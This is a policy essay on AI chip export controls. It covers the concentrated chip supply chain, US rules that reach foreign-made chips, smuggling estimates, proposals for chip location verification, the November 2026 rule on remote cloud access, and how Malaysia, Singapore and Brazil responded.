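Russia's messaging system is good evidence that threats lead countries to build substitutes. CIPS is weaker evidence, because Zhou attributes much of its recent growth to multinational companies that want to reduce currency risk and manage their cash more easily. Critics of the overuse argument can also point out that the substitutes remain small. Cipriani and colleagues found in early 2023 that some were well established at home but none was widely used across borders. A bank that joins a new messaging network can use it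 to reach only the other members, and joining does not give the bank access to dollars.

Worldwide shares can nonetheless understate how much a substitute protects a particular country. Russia does not need a network that reaches every bank in the world if it can pay its main trading partners without SWIFT. Suppose most countries would still lose 80 if excluded, but a country that trades mainly with China could use a substitute to reduce its loss to 40. If the chance of punishment is 0.5, that country's expected penalty falls from 40 to 20, which is less than the 25 it would cost to comply. The threat still works against a country that trades mainly with Europe, because its expected penalty remains 40. Substitutes can therefore protect the countries most likely to face exclusion long before they noticeably reduce the hub's share of world payments.

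## AI chips: a concentrated supply chain under export control

A company cut off from the best AI chips has fewer options than a bank cut off from SWIFT, which can still send its instructions another way. The machines, factories and memory behind the chips come from a handful of firms that a newcomer would need many years to match. Since October 2022 the United States has used this concentration as a chokepoint to keep advanced chips from one rival, China. It has only once had a rule that offered chips to most of the world in return for meeting its security conditions, and that rule lasted four months in 2025.

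### From lithography to design

An AI chip performs very large numbers of multiplications at once, as training and running a model require. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes how companies make one. A designer such as Nvidia sends a blueprint to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The foundry prints the circuits on silicon with lithography machines, the most advanced of which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The foundry then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

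A few firms lead at each step. The foundry shares below are TrendForce estimates reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). The memory shares, which add up to 101 per cent, come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026).

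| Step | Leading firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Fabrication of all kinds of chips | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 72.5%, 5.9% and 5.4% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia (United States), ahead of Google, Amazon and AMD (United States) and Huawei (China) | Nvidia: over 66% of AI computing capacity in use, late 2025 |

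The leading company at a step in the supply chain can change quickly. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports the investment firm Bernstein's estimate that Samsung overtook SK hynix in memory in the third quarter. Both companies are South Korean, so the same government has authority over them either way.

The fabrication figures understate the concentration in AI, because TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, including those that Google, Amazon and AMD design. A buyer who switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on TSMC, and TSMC depends on ASML. The early steps in the supply chain are therefore the most central. They also meet Drezner's condition for a lasting hub, because replacing them would take massive fixed investment. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per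 cent in China, including chips China makes itself.

American regulators have authority over all the banks that clear dollars in New York, but no government has comparable authority over the chip supply chain, which runs through the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Export law normally covers goods that leave a country's territory. The United States extends its export law to some goods made abroad through its foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to an item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The item must also be of a controlled type, or be on its way to a controlled country or buyer.

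If a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it, even if the chip never enters the United States, because TSMC makes it with American machines. If TSMC delivers without a licence, the US government can fine it and forbid American firms to supply it, and no advanced foundry can run for long without American machines and spare parts.

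The United States used the rule in this way against Huawei, China's leading electronics company, in 2020, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. In October 2022 it extended the rule to advanced chips bound for China in general. The threat works much like the one against SWIFT in 2018.

For lithography, Washington has relied more on the Dutch government, which has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, calls this the clearest success of the controls. Feith, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council and is now at the Hudson Institute think tank, also complains that China still buys enormous volumes of other chipmaking equipment from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, which undercuts American suppliers.

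When the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. A bill called the MATCH Act would press both countries to align with American controls, and would apply those controls to their products if they did not. American toolmakers would gain if their competitors faced the same limits, but the bill is also meant to stop Chinese chipmakers from buying from Japanese suppliers when American ones refuse, as financial havens once turned from New York to London. Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains, also aims in part to protect sensitive technology.

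### Chips designed to fit the rules

The October 2022 controls covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia soon began selling Chinese buyers versions with slower links. In October 2023 Washington dropped the link-speed test, which brought those versions under control, and required licences for exports to many more countries from which buyers might send chips on to China. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rules, much as banks had rearranged their loans to fit the 8 per cent capital ratio. The H20 had far less processing power but fast memory. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when Washington required a licence for them too.

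In December 2024 the United States also restricted the inputs China needs to make its own chips, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more types of manufacturing equipment. It added 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List of firms that need a licence to buy controlled American goods.

Policy towards finished chips then loosened. The Trump administration reversed its H20 decision in July 2025, and in December it agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the terms. The bureau, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, used to refuse licences for such chips by default. Since 15 January 2026, it has reviewed applications case by case for chips that stay below two limits.

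One limit is 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The other is a total processing performance of 21,000, which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which is under the limit. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceeds that limit.

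The exporter must certify that the sales will not make American customers wait longer, and it can ship to China no more than half as many units as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must run know-your-customer checks and keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely. This last condition is hard to enforce, a problem Denmark also had with foreign banks. The bureau can refuse the next licence, but it cannot easily inspect a data centre in Shanghai, and the Chinese government has no reason to inspect one for it.

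Few H200s reached China even after the United States allowed their export. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says Nvidia had made about 250,000 more by early March but reportedly stopped production while waiting for Beijing to approve imports. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. Feith suggests that some officials in Beijing want to make Chinese labs rely on Huawei, and that others may be waiting for Blackwells or already getting better chips by other routes. Unlike Iran with SWIFT, China hesitated to accept access when Washington offered it, which limits what Washington can ask for in return.

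Congress may now narrow the offer. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

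### The diffusion rule graded countries

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 came closest to what a financial club does. It divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, and about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. All other countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, were in Tier 2 and had a cap. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the cap as a total processing performance of 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027. That equals about 49,900 H100 or H200 chips, at 15,832 per chip.

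A Tier 2 country could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. A company could also apply to become a "validated end user", which let it build data centres outside the national cap. To qualify, it had to meet American standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff screening. Companies from the United States and the eighteen allies also had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI compute in those countries, with no more than 7 per cent in any one Tier 2 country.

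Unlike the SWIFT bans, these terms set out what an outsider had to do to gain access and applied the cap automatically if it did nothing, much as FATCA applied its 30 per cent deduction. In the compliance test, however, L is only the value of the chips a country wants above its cap. A country that needed 20,000 chips by 2027 would have lost nothing by refusing to sign, while one that planned to install 200,000 would have lost a great deal. The rule would therefore have put pressure on a few countries with ambitious plans, such as the Gulf states, India and Malaysia, and had little effect on most others.

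The United States also wrote the rule alone. The eighteen allies had no vote on the standard, and the rule put some EU members in Tier 1 and others, such as Poland, in Tier 2. Nvidia objected that the caps would cost it sales and send customers to Chinese suppliers. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it, so nobody can tell whether Tier 2 governments would have changed their laws to get more chips. Washington was able to write such conditions but also to abandon them within four months, which gives outsiders a reason not to invest in meeting the next set.

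Withdrawing the diffusion rule had an unintended effect because the rule had absorbed earlier restrictions on sales to Chinese companies outside China. Feith argues that dropping it without a replacement let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore buy Blackwell chips for months. In May 2026 the US government told sellers that they needed a licence for such sales. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports a further rule in November.

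### How many chips smugglers move

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all the compute in China, but only 3 per cent of the world's. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) compares more than 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

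Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say buyers diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total for false or overstated claims, then increased it for undiscovered cases, assuming that about a quarter of diversion comes to light. This gave a median of 530,000. It then multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gave a median of 700,000.

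The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but both depend on uncertain inputs. The detection rate draws on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not apply to chips. About 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the first method come from two cases, one involving servers from the American company Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. No court has yet ruled on most of the allegations.

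Customs records provide a check that does not depend on accusations. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. That gap of more than $3 billion is large, although countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

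Smuggling continues because smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who pays the manufacturer's price and loses everything in each intercepted shipment still makes money if the authorities intercept fewer than a third of shipments at the lower resale price, or fewer than half at the higher one. Prison sentences raise the risk much more for people in the United States than for a buyer in China, where selling these chips is legal. The profit from holding out (D in the compliance test) also grows as the controls tighten, as it did for the last secrecy havens.

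The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to prove diversion. Grunewald reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of them. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. It rented many of its chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies over the internet, which was generally legal.

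Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips afterwards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). On 8 December 2026, American prosecutors charged a Chinese executive with helping Megaspeed send chips to China (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). He has not stood trial, and prosecutors describe him as a fugitive. If they are right about the scheme, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, could not reliably say where one of its biggest customers in the region kept them. If Nvidia's later count was right, the alleged total behind Epoch AI's first method falls from 282,000 to about 171,000.

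### What China can make itself

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC makes most of them. Epoch AI compares their expected output in 2026 with Nvidia's:

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit operations per second, current flagship chip | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Transistors per square millimetre, newest process | 113 million | 224 million |

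On these estimates, Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. Even that output depends on foreign parts, as some 430,000 of its chips use Samsung memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Half of the total use a slower kind of memory because China makes so little HBM. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print fine circuits in several passes with older equipment, which costs more and spoils more chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly puts Huawei at about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, falling to 2 per cent in 2027.

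These percentages exaggerate the gap that matters to a Chinese lab, however, because Nvidia sells to the whole world. Huawei's chips are also cheaper. If its newest chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's equivalent offers 3.4 times as much processing per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Much of the work of running a trained model depends on bandwidth. Huawei also links 384 chips into one fast system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, which partly makes up for the weakness of each chip but requires more hardware.

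In the compliance test, s is the share of lost business that an outsider cannot replace. This share is still high for training the largest models and lower for running existing ones. Smuggled chips reduce it further. The median estimate of smuggling up to 2025 equals about nine months of Huawei's 2026 output.

### Checking where a chip is

The Bureau of Industry and Security has few staff to follow chips through many countries and shell companies, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out. One proposal is for the chips to report their location. The most promising version, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, has a trusted server send a chip a message and measure how long the reply takes.

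The time a chip takes to answer a server limits how far away it can be, because a signal in optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It cannot be in China, whose closest point is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can cause one. The method can therefore clear an honest owner but only raise suspicion about a smuggler. A smuggler might also switch the chip off or try to extract the secret key that identifies it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) considers a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* disputes that it would work at scale, and objects that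 a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. A company in Shenzhen, for example, may be using a chip in Singapore.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require such checks. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose location signals or settle for periodic audits, which a smuggler could prepare for. The requirement would not affect chips already in China. The act is one of the measures that lawmakers want in the defence bill.

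The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, that the company could implement them. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Chip companies' public doubts are weak evidence about feasibility, because the companies bear the cost of tracking and may lose sales from it.

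### Do the controls hold China back?

Feith argues that the export controls do constrain China, because Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia, the heads of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all described a lack of advanced chips as a major constraint, and smugglers would not go to such trouble for chips that China could replace. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the same case and adds that better algorithms are no substitute for compute, because labs need compute to discover them. Anthropic says Chinese labs are only months behind American ones because of their talent, gaps in the controls, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It believes that closing those gaps could give American labs a lead of 12 to 24 months.

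Anthropic competes with these labs, so it would gain from controls that left them with fewer chips. American AI companies also complain of shortages, so a Chinese executive's complaint shows that chips are scarce but not how much of the scarcity the controls cause. The manufacturing evidence is stronger, because SMIC's difficulties result directly from its lack of EUV machines.

Critics reply that the controls speed up the search for substitutes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion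 parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that Huawei's individual chips were a generation behind American ones but that large clusters could make up the difference. A month earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the export controls a failure and said they had halved his company's share of the Chinese market. Both men had a commercial interest in what they said, since Huawei wants customers to trust its chips and Nvidia wants to sell in China. The Chinese government, which denounced the American chip bills in July as a threat to global supply chains, wants the controls lifted.

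Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls, so its drive for self-reliance doesn't depend on them. This shows that China would have built a chip industry anyway, but not that it would have built one as fast. The H200 decision is a better test. If exclusion were the main cause of substitution, renewed access should slow it down, yet *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that the sales did not appear to alter China's push for its own chips. By then, though, the US had changed the rules several times, and a government that expects to lose access again will keep developing its own chips regardless of what it can buy today.

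The two readings are easier to reconcile if controls on finished chips are considered separately from controls on the machines that make them. Chip controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, while controls on machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can supply. Chip controls alone would probably strengthen Huawei, but the present combination has so far kept its output low even as it gains customers. These controls slow China without binding it to a rule, because no safety standard it could adopt would give it access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Like a Russian bank cut off from SWIFT, China has no reason to change its conduct in the hope of regaining access.

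### Rare earths and the cost of retaliation

China can also hurt the countries that control the chip supply chain. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in cars, weapons and industrial machinery. In April 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Within weeks some carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan had to stop production lines.

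China used this power against export controls that autumn. At the end of September the Commerce Department issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half-owned by a listed one. On 9 October China announced much wider licensing requirements for rare earths. They covered foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, closely copying the American method of controlling products made abroad. Three weeks later Presidents Trump and Xi met, and both governments suspended their new rules. Feith says that the administration shelved the Affiliates Rule, letting listed companies keep buying through their subsidiaries, because Beijing had threatened retaliation. The deal also covered tariffs, so China may have gained more from its power over rare earths than the suspension of the rule.

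Few targets of financial clubs could retaliate in this way. Nauru and Liechtenstein had nothing that the United States needed, and Japan, which had the most bargaining power in 1987, used it to soften the terms of an accord it then joined. Fear of retaliation makes the club less likely to carry out its threat, which lowers p in the compliance test. The outsider can then be better off refusing, even though it needs the chips as much as before.

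Retaliation in rare earths also takes effect faster than chip controls, because a car factory stops within weeks without magnets, whereas a lab without new chips falls behind over years. China's control of rare earths may not last as long, because the ores exist in many countries and refining them is far easier than building an EUV machine, but new mines and refineries still take years to open.

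## Cloud computing: access that can be watched and withdrawn

Once a chip has reached its buyer, neither the maker nor the government that licensed the sale has much control over its use. A company that rents chips over the internet continues to depend on the cloud provider that owns them. The provider opens the customer's account, takes payment, measures use and can end the service within minutes. This makes rented compute more like a correspondent bank account, which the bank in New York can watch and close.

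A cloud provider can learn a good deal about a customer's computing from the bill alone. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 Nvidia H100s for 30 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training, so the customer can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. The largest training runs use more than a hundred times as many, so the provider can rule out a frontier training run without looking at the customer's data. A company that bought the same chips would not have to tell anyone how it used them.

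### Who owns the rented compute

Most new AI compute ends up in the United States, and a few American companies, chiefly Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, own more than half of the world's total, by Epoch AI's estimates. These companies keep much of it for their own models, so outsiders can rent less from them than that share suggests.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), looked at what nine large cloud providers offered to customers and found AI computing hubs in only about thirty countries. American companies ran 87 of the hubs, or about two-thirds, Chinese companies ran 39 and European companies ran six. The count doesn't reflect the size of each hub, but it shows how few countries host any.

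The three researchers also distinguish the country where a data centre stands from the home countries of its owner and its chip designer. A data centre in Malaysia may belong to a Singaporean company, contain American chips and serve a customer in Shenzhen. Malaysia can inspect the building, Singapore can give orders to the owner, and the United States can block the owner from getting more chips.

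### Two ways around the chip controls

Companies headquartered in China had two ways to use controlled chips outside the country. One was to buy them through a foreign subsidiary. The United States has required a licence for such sales since November 2023. The AI diffusion rule later absorbed this requirement, and when the United States dropped the rule, sellers could not tell whether the requirement had lapsed too.

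Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security on 31 May 2026 confirmed that it had not. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advised exporters to trace the ultimate owners of their customers. But the guidance did not require legitimate data centres to stop using or servicing chips they already had. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the bureau was clarifying requirements in place since 2023. If so, any subsidiary that bought chips without a licence during the year of confusion had received them unlawfully, but the guidance did nothing to recover them.

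The other way was to rent chips. In 2009, and again in 2014, the bureau took the view that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter therefore needed a licence to ship a chip to Shenzhen, but the owner of the same chip in Malaysia could rent it to a company in Shenzhen without one. Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese companies this way.

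### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued an interim final rule targeting rentals, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect three days later, with comments due only afterwards. Outsiders had less say than non-members of the Basel Committee, who can comment on a draft before the committee adopts it.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre anywhere abroad that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by asking no questions. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including their direct and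 indirect owners.

A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. A data centre that already served them has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will decide each application on its merits.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate total processing performance of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as a single network. This equals about 758 H100s, which is far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time but enough to run one for many users. The rule's main stated target is the training of advanced models, but it could therefore also affect ordinary commercial services.

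A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers more likely than most countries to let chips reach China. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this part if they file monthly reports. The exemption favours American cloud firms over local competitors and steers chips towards companies that Washington can give orders to directly.

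The bureau threatens countries as well as companies. If a government tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from the country, require more licences or lower its standing in the export control system. The country could then lose sales unrelated to computing, which raises L, the value of access in the compliance test.

How much an individual data centre stands to lose by breaking the rule depends on what it expects to earn from new chips. The rule mostly puts conditions on the supply of chips, and does not make renting out compute an export in itself. Washington cannot switch off the chips already running in Malaysia. Suppose an operator earns 100 a year, half of it from Chinese customers, and could replace 30 of that 50 if it dropped them. Complying would cost it 20. Suppose also that keeping them without a licence carries a 50 per cent chance of losing all future chips.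 The operator would comply if it expected new chips to earn it 60 a year, because it would stand to lose 30 on average, but it would keep its Chinese customers if it expected only 20, because it would stand to lose 10. The threat is therefore weakest against operators that already have all the chips they want, although fines would change these figures.

### Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil respond

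Malaysia has the most at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of all the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply with the US rules on AI chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing terms and which services the centres could still provide to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once the United States formally sent it the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

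On 24 November, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List. Within about a day, Malaysia's trade ministry had arranged for data centre operators to be told not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. Malaysia was passing on an American blacklist to its own companies, much as the Bahamian regulator passed on FATF's warnings. Malaysia may have acted partly for its own reasons, since it was already investigating whether companies had illegally re-exported chips.

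On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted that American companies could send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but refused to let similar conditions apply to Chinese and other investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its chip and electronics industries. Most of his remarks concerned chip factories, so they do not show what Malaysia will do about Chinese companies that rent compute there.

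Singapore's ministries said they did not condone companies using their links with the country to get round other countries' export controls. They were also asking the United States how to secure "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). On 17 November, Brazil's government was still assessing the rule's effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The rule could affect both the purchase of a federal supercomputer and the private data centres that Brazil encourages through a special programme, according to Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*. The bureau did not explain why it had included Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the reason may be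 a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok, the Chinese-founded video service, plans a data centre.

Investors reacted before any licence decision. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the data centre business, fell as much as 19 per cent during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A property consultant in Johor, Malaysia's main data centre hub, told Mustaffa that projects dependent on Chinese customers might struggle to raise money. An anonymous former project manager guessed that up to half of the capacity already contracted in South-East Asia might never be built. Lenders who avoid projects dependent on Chinese customers would add to the penalty without any order from Washington, as Morse believed banks did after a FATF listing.

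Cloud operators must apply for a licence, drop Chinese customers or keep them below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separation could be an honest way to stay within the limit, but it resembles how banks rearranged their assets to meet the 8 per cent capital ratio. The number of operators that have really given up Chinese business will be clearer after the February deadline.

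### What a provider knows about its customer

Cloud providers now have duties much like banks' know-your-customer checks and, like banks, pay for them themselves. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a different version, under which American providers and their foreign resellers would verify foreign customers and report some large training runs. The November rule also covers foreign-owned providers, because they need American chips.

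The two kinds of business see different things, and a company that offers a hosted model, which users reach only through its servers, sees more than either:

| | Bank | Cloud provider | Provider of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Client and declared owners | Client and declared owners, if it checks | Client and declared owners, if it checks |
| Volume | Amount of each payment | Number of chips and hours of use | Number and length of requests |
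| Purpose | Other party to each payment, and sometimes the reason | Little beyond the pattern of use | Text of requests and answers |
| Sanction | Freeze or close the account | Stop the service | Stop the service |

Cloud customers often encrypt their data, and business customers expect the provider not to read it. The provider can still infer something about a customer's work from patterns in its computing use. Training a large model keeps many closely linked chips busy for weeks, whereas the load from running a model tends to rise and fall with user demand. These patterns can be misleading, and they reveal little about what a model is for.

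The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products an app shows its users. A Chinese video company could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and use some of them to train a language model. The provider knows how many chips the company has rented, but it may have to take the company's word for how the chips are used.

Customers can also hide behind intermediaries. A Singaporean reseller may rent chips from a data centre and pass the access on to a Chinese company. The rule covers this indirect access, but the data centre sees only the reseller's account and what the reseller discloses. A data centre with idle servers has an incentive not to look closely at a customer who pays on time, as did the firms that offered Findley and his colleagues anonymous companies. Export officials, unlike Danish tax officials, have no domestic record of income or bank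 transfers to compare with the provider's report.

### Refusing access to a hosted model

A company can set such conditions without any government order. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, barred any company from using its services if more than 50 per cent of it is owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places Anthropic does not serve, such as China. It had already refused service inside those places, but Chinese companies could still subscribe through subsidiaries elsewhere. Under the new terms, a company in Singapore loses access if a Chinese parent owns 60 per cent of it, even if all its staff and customers are outside China.

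Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that the companies could use its models to improve competing ones. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the policy would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Giving up that revenue makes the commitment more credible, although Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep rivals from copying its models.

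An ownership test is difficult to apply. A company may pass even though a Chinese investor with a 49 per cent stake controls it in practice. Other customers may lie about who they are. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one network of resellers had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic could close each account it found, but the network could open another. The ban also does little harm to an excluded customer if a competitor offers a similar model, because s, the share of the lost business that the customer cannot replace, is then small. A refusal by one provider therefore has much less effect than a refusal by all the leading ones.

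### Training, running and owning

A cloud provider has the most power over a customer that wants to train a large model. Training needs thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, so it is hard to disguise, and few other providers have that much capacity. The provider can demand proof of ownership beforehand, cap the number of chips and stop the run. But it cannot undo a finished run, and the customer can copy the trained model to other machines. If the provider stops the run early, the customer may still keep a partly trained version.

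Running a model is easier to move and split up. Suppose a company needs 800 H100s to serve its users, and each copy of its model fits on eight. It can place ten copies with each of ten unconnected providers. Each provider would supply 80 chips, with a total processing performance of about 1.3 million, roughly a tenth of the threshold in the November rule. A single data centre that supplied all 800 would need a licence. Any of the ten providers can end its own service, but unless they share customer records, none can see the whole operation or stop it. The maker of a hosted model can do more, because it keeps the model on its own servers and can refuse individual requests as well as customers.

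A customer with its own hardware has no cloud provider to check or stop it. This is true of Chinese companies that run their own models on Huawei chips and of the American companies that train models in their own data centres. A government with authority over the supply chain can still withhold the next generation of chips, and one with authority over the owner can demand records or inspect the site.

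## Open models, distillation and researchers: how AI capability spreads

A company that owns its chips still needs a capable model to run on them. It can download a published one, train its own on the answers of a stronger model, or hire people who know how to build one. Governments find all three harder to stop than a shipment of chips.

### Published weights

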